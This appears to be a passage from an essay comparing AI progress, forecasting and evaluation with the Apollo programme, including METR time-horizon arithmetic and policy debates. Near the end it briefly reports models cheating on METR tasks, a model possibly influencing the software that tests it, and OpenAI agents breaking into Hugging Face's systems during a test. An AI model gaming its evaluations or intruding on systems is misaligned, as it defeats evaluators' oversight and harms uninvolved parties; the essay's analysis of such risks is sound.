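People who compared AI with Apollo in 2025 and 2026 were mostly arguing about how to organise or pay for the work. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, objected to the commission's proposal, arguing that a secret military programme would concentrate power and damage public trust, and might provoke a race that China could win. They preferred Apollo as a model because it was a public, civilian effort that also trained students and produced useful technology. Their version would pay for education, energy, safety research and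 technical approaches that private companies neglect.

Chessen and Martell's argument for openness does not depend on how close AGI is. But Apollo is an awkward model for the rest of their argument, because they want AI to spread through the whole economy and expect it to be valuable in countless fields. NASA concentrated its money on one destination, and the program's wider benefits were by-products.

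In November 2025, the Trump administration began the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI. The President's order called it comparable "in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, called it the largest marshalling of federal scientific resources since Apollo, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's moonshot*. A critic at CAFE found it telling that the order invoked a project to build a bomb rather than Apollo or the Human Genome Project.

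Genesis has a deadline, like Kennedy's goal. CSIS's *The Genesis Mission* gives the aim as doubling American scientific productivity in ten years, which requires growth of about 7 per cent a year. But people can disagree about how to measure scientific productivity, and a doubling could come from a change in the measure.

Anthropic had described some of its security goals as "moonshot R&D projects". In response, *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* (2026) argues that Apollo worked because each mission had to meet set criteria before the next could fly, and because people other than a system's builders also judged it. It proposes that outside evaluators get at least sixty business days with a new model, compared with the ten METR had with Claude Opus 5.5.

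The essay's proposal is reasonable, but its history is too flattering to NASA. NASA sent Apollo 8 around the Moon before any crew had flown the lunar lander, partly because the lander was late. This contradicts the essay's claim that NASA skipped no step and never changed a milestone to suit the schedule. The 1967 fire also involved a hazard that Hornig's second panel had described almost six years earlier. NASA's long pause after the fire supports the essay's argument better than the agency's earlier conduct does.

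None of these comparisons measures how far AI is from its goals, because a government could copy Apollo's budget, openness or test procedures whether AGI was three or fifty years away.

### Two doubling times

The closest thing to a numerical comparison is between the length of the longest American spaceflight and the length of task that AI can complete. Both grew roughly exponentially, at similar rates:

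| | Longest American spaceflight | AI time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Hours in flight | Hours a person would need for the task |
| How a new value arises | One crew completes one flight | METR fits a curve to many attempts and finds where success is 50 per cent |
| Doubling time | 5.4 months, from May 1961 to December 1965 | 6.5 months since 2019; 4.3 months since 2023; 3.6 months in the November 2026 update |

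The first two AI figures come from METR's January estimates. Their similarity to the flight record is a coincidence, because the quantities have almost nothing in common. An astronaut on an eight-day flight spends eight days in space, but an agent may finish an eight-hour task in an hour.

Neither measure adds up separate short efforts, which is sensible because both are meant to capture difficulties that appear only when work continues without a break. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because an agent could solve them separately, and repeating Shepard's flight would not have lengthened the flight record.

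Flight durations would have been a poor guide to the date of the Moon landing. Apollo 11 lasted 763 times as long as Freedom 7, or 9.6 doublings. At 5.4 months per doubling, flights would have reached that length about 52 months after May 1961, in late August 1965. Gemini 5 flew that month for almost exactly as long as Apollo 11 later did. The landing came 47 months after Gemini 5 because American astronauts could stay in space for eight days but still had no lander and had never docked with another craft. Anyone making this forecast in 1961 would also have needed to know the doubling time in advance.

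The record did not double again until 1973, seven and a half years after Gemini 7, when the first crew of the Skylab space station stayed up for 28 days. Lunar missions did not need longer flights, and money became scarcer. Gangale (2026), in *Apollo, Artemis, and beyond*, notes that NASA's appropriations peaked in fiscal year 1966 and then fell as steeply as they had risen.

The flight record up to December 1965 showed no sign of that slowdown. METR faces the same difficulty. It fits an exponential to the time horizons because it has seen no sign of slowing. But a curve that eventually levels off looks exponential at first, and small changes in the early data can produce very different estimates of where it will level off.

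To get a date from the AI curve, a forecaster also has to decide what length of task would amount to AGI. Starting from 40 hours, the arithmetic gives these waits in months:

| Target | Doublings | At 3.6 months each | At 4.3 months | At 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 2.1 | 7 | 9 | 13 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | 20 | 24 | 36 |
| A forty-year career (80,000 hours) | 11.0 | 39 | 47 | 71 |

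The answers range from seven months to almost six years, and METR's data give no reason to choose one target over another. If the starting point is instead the horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes estimated from OpenAI's own records, and the horizon doubles every five months, it would reach a working year in about 49 months.

Errors in the measurements matter less than these choices. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. A consistent error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but at 3.6 months per doubling, that would shift a date by only about four months. The doubling time itself could be wrong if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

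Dates can also move for reasons that a trend curve doesn't include. Hornig's first panel gave 1975 as the date for a landing. Within six months, Kennedy had set a deadline of 1970 because he was willing to pay for it. AI forecasts moved just as sharply in autumn 2026, but because of new evidence. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50 per cent. After METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected one in 2027, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance to the speed-up they inferred from the report. They also assume that nobody deliberately slows development, so a political decision could move the date later.

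### Test pilots and benchmarks

The 1961 dispute between flight surgeons and academic scientists has a counterpart in AI, where some people judge models by their daily work and others by formal tests.

Optimism rests on different evidence in the two cases, however. In 1961, NASA drew confidence from practical experience, while the scientists who wanted measurements were worried. With AI, the impressive figures come from formal tests, and Naam uses records of everyday work at OpenAI and Google to argue that the models are much less capable than those figures suggest. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from 1961 that practical people are usually right and testers too cautious. A test is informative about the conditions it reproduces, such as a weightless arc in an aircraft or a well-specified programming task.

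Better tests could narrow the disagreement. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's new tasks that require judgement, but told MIT Technology Review that much more work was needed.

Unlike Hornig's panel, AI evaluators have to consider whether the subject has influenced the test. An astronaut had no way of altering a centrifuge's readings. According to *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it, and acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence such a test. Models have also cheated on METR's tasks. A good score may therefore need investigation before evaluators can treat it as a measurement.

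The comparison is weakest on who bears the risk. Hornig's panel had put Shepard's chance of dying at 5 to 10 per cent, but he was a test pilot who had volunteered and understood the danger. If the flight surgeons had been wrong, the main victim would have been one man, and NASA could have stopped before launching another.

Hugging Face did not volunteer for the test in which OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. A released model is also used by many people at once, so the same fault can appear in many places before anyone has examined the first case. If a model did serious harm in one task in a million, it would do so about a thousand times in a billion tasks.

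Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, meaning to make it reliably pursue what its developers intend. They want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. The test pilots' method works only if people survive the early failures and learn from them. If Lifland and colleagues are right about the danger, developers could not count on either.
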